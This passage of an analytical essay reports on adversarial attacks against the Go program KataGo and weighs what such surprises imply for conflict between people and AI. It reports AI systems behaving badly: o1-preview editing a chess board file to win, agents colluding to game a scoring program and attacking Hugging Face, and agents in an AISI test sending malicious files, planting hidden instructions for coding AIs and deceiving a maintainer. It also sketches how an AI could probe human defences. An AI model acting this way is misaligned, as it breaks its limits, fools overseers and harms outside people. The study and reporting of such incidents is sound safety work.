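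Even the people best placed to judge got part of the outcome wrong. Tlaxcala's leaders bet correctly that the Mexica would lose, and they expected to share in the victory. Spain gave them privileges that it denied to other native peoples, but eventually ruled them too.

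## Unexpected moves by AI systems and against them

The conquistadors had better weapons than the people they surprised, but surprise can also let a weak player beat a far stronger one. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture the other's stones by enclosing them completely.

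### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

KataGo, a free program released in 2019, learned Go by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program only to beat it. The attacker began with random moves and played over a million games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, against copies of KataGo that did not learn from them.

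Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see its output, but they didn't use the numbers inside the network. When the attacker looked ahead, it used that output to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It would have learned very little from losing every game, so it trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and then moved on to later ones.

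The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of its games, but only against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a simple rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, and it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning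 at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Yet the same attacker loses to human amateurs, who have almost no chance against KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three players. The attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 600 points, but it would also have to be rated below the amateurs, who are far weaker than KataGo. A forecaster who relied on ratings would have been nearly certain that KataGo would beat the attacker, and would almost always have been wrong.

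KataGo misjudged the positions that the attacker's moves led to, although all of those moves were on its list of legal moves. A weaker side can therefore surprise a stronger one even in a contest with a fixed set of moves.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it by studying records of the attacker's games. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

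Pelrine and others have used the method against several other top programs. The attacking program did much worse against opponents it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Finding the weakness took an enormous amount of practice, and players who had used KataGo for about three years seem never to have exploited it. Once the weakness was known, a person could adapt the method to new opponents more easily than the program could.

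### Repairing the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against an updated KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games against the same version while KataGo was looking much further ahead.

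Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was the developers' method of practising from chosen positions. Another put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. The last used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the design of KataGo's network was to blame. Each time, Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished program. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, gives one further result for December 2023. The table shows how often an attacker trained against each version won:

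| Version of the program | Attacker's wins, 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins, deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence against the ring | 97% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | not given | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | not given | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

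The deeper search examined ten million positions per move in the first row, 100,000 in the second and 65,536 in the others.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find all the variations about equally easy to avoid, but a program that had learned to resist one often lost to the next. The December 2023 version of KataGo also had an unrelated weakness: it gave away two stones for no good reason. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of its games when KataGo looked only a little way ahead.

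Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that expose its mistakes. They take the results as a sign that attack is easier than defence. But by their own figures, finding new attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The attackers succeeded partly because they could adapt to a program that could no longer change. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program update itself during an attack, which would remove that advantage.

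*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. This is encouraging, but the network was tested against an attacker that Wang and colleagues had already built. Earlier defences also did well against existing attackers and then lost to new ones.

KataGo's weakness may be poor evidence about more general systems, because KataGo can't learn during a match. A person who lost two rings of stones in the same way would look out for a third, and a more general AI might do the same. Tseng and colleagues argue, however, that if a superhuman program can't be made reliable in a game with fixed rules, making one reliable in the outside world will be even harder.

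### A champion with a head start

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the AI program KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone head start. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values that head start at about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had said that winning even one game would be a success, and some analysts thought he might need six stones.

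Shin studied KataGo for months, but the newspapers describe ordinary, careful play rather than the ring trick. In the second game he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. This resembles titotal's approach of exchanging pieces against Stockfish. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5.

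Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. More randomness usually helps the losing side, so a version of KataGo built for games where its opponent gets a head start, as Leela Queen Odds is in chess, might have beaten him.

Three games are too few to measure the odds. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of the three games 22% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But the result suggests that experts had overestimated the head start a top human needs in a closed contest where both players' games are on record.

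### Practising on the same opponent

The attackers in Wang and colleagues' experiments had two advantages that generals rarely have. They could lose any number of games, and KataGo did not learn from beating them.

Suppose that each attempt at something new has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a decisive weakness. A side with a million attempts and no penalty for failure will almost certainly find one, while a general who tries something new in each of twenty battles has a 0.02% chance. If the general can make unlimited attempts but each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign, his chance is still only about 0.1%. The attackers did better than blind trial and error because they improved gradually as they played, but they still needed a huge number of games.

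In a conflict between people and an AI, people would probably have this opportunity first. While a model is running on its developer's computers, the developer can copy it, put the copies in any situation and start again after each attempt. If researchers found a reliable way to make the model blunder, others could learn it, as Pelrine learned the ring trick from game records. This assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere and that the copy stays up to date. If an escaped model went on learning, people would be practising against an old version, and an attack that worked on that version might fail against the new one, as the original ring attack did against the retrained KataGo.

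An AI could practise on people's defences too. It could copy much of the software that an army or a bank uses and look for flaws in private. It can't copy a person, but it could try the same approach on thousands of individuals who don't know one another and learn what works on average, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with nearly 19,000 conversations. This becomes harder once people start to warn each other. Governments and armies are harder still to practise on, because there are few of them and they remember earlier attempts.

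### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated characters played hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Both teams could keep learning. The program rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and nobody told either team what the boxes and ramps were for.

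The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders then locked the ramps where the seekers couldn't use them. Later the seekers discovered they could ride on a moving box, which the researchers had not expected, and the hiders began locking all the boxes too. Baker and colleagues counted six phases of strategy, each of which put pressure on the other team to adapt.

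As with the new moves in matching pennies, each discovery helped a team only until its opponents found a reply. But the two teams learned in the same way and had equal practice, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one team were much better at learning. The teams could also lose millions of rounds while they looked for a reply, whereas a side in a war might not survive the first surprise.

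### Tampering with a chess game

The hide-and-seek teams used their world in unexpected ways, but they were still playing hide-and-seek. In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some language models stopped playing the intended game. It told seven models to win against the chess engine Stockfish, which none of them could beat by playing chess. According to Morris (2025) in *Sore loser*, the models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them change the game's files or make Stockfish choose their moves for them.

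Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, reports that Palisade ran hundreds of chess games with each model between 10 January and 13 February. Without any hint from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games, so about five in six of its attempts failed. In one game, it wrote in its notes that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the board position, giving itself such a strong advantage that Stockfish resigned.

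The other models tested were o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview. According to TIME, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such tricks only when the researchers prompted them to. So how often a model tampers with a game depends on its instructions as well as its abilities. All seven models are now old, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

The study and its press coverage drew criticism. One reader of Schneier's blog thought that o1-preview had correctly worked out which game it was really playing, and had not cheated. Another asked why anyone would let a chess player change system files. López and Alfaro, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, objected that TIME's story implied that the models had a basic form of consciousness.

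These are good reasons not to treat the study as proof that the models were dishonest or conscious. But the researchers had left the set of possible actions open, which let o1-preview find a way to win that wasn't a chess move. Stockfish was much better at chess but couldn't act on files. Even a 6% success rate is far better than o1-preview's chance of winning with legal moves. The study therefore supports the claim that allowing more kinds of action can help the side with broader abilities, even if it is much weaker at the original game.

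Stockfish evaluates whatever position it receives, so this chess example doesn't show that tampering works against an opponent who can respond. A human player would have noticed that the pieces had moved, and could have complained to the referee or put them back.

### Agents on real networks

In 2026, AI agents acted on real computer networks in ways their testers had not authorised. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and carry out many steps without supervision.

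The largest incident took place during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could exploit security flaws. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, later investigated it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheating.

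According to METR's full report, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators concluded that the main purpose was apparently to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents thus attacked a real company to do well on a test, which is much further outside the intended contest than editing a chess file.

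This attack succeeded against an organisation with its own security staff, so unexpected moves by AI agents can work against more than passive programs like Stockfish. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, only three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them.

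The large number of agents helped them share discoveries, but it also gave them more ways to be noticed. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the attack, the chance that at least one would expose it is 50%. Karnofsky's argument about an army of AI copies assumes that the copies would work together. In July hundreds of agents did so without anyone telling them to, but about 500 of those on the board did not join the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the activity to be malicious.

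The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so their account of what the agents were trying to do is provisional. OpenAI also removed some information from the report, though the investigators say none of it was important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. According to Scientific American, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other five models took none.

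AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed system. Willison (2026) adds in *Incident Report* that the models' safety filters were off. Because the test was set up to see what the models could do, the rate of 10 runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often they would behave this way in ordinary use. The test does show that some models will target outsiders when they can, even if the task doesn't call for it.

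The agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. They left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. In the case AISI found most striking, a Mythos 5 agent persisted in a possibly deceptive approach to a software maintainer to get its code accepted. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI says that all the attempts against outsiders failed and that, as far as it knows, nobody was harmed.

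AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the incident within about an hour. As in the OpenAI case, people could respond effectively as soon as they knew what was happening, because they controlled the computers the agents were running on. It would be harder to stop an agent that had its own computers.

The agents in both incidents were trying to complete a test, and they may have put little effort into staying hidden or keeping themselves running. So people stopping them quickly is weak evidence that people could stop an AI that was trying to win a conflict with them. The record also includes only actions that somebody noticed. An agent that acted outside its limits without leaving unusual traffic would not appear in AISI's count of 19.
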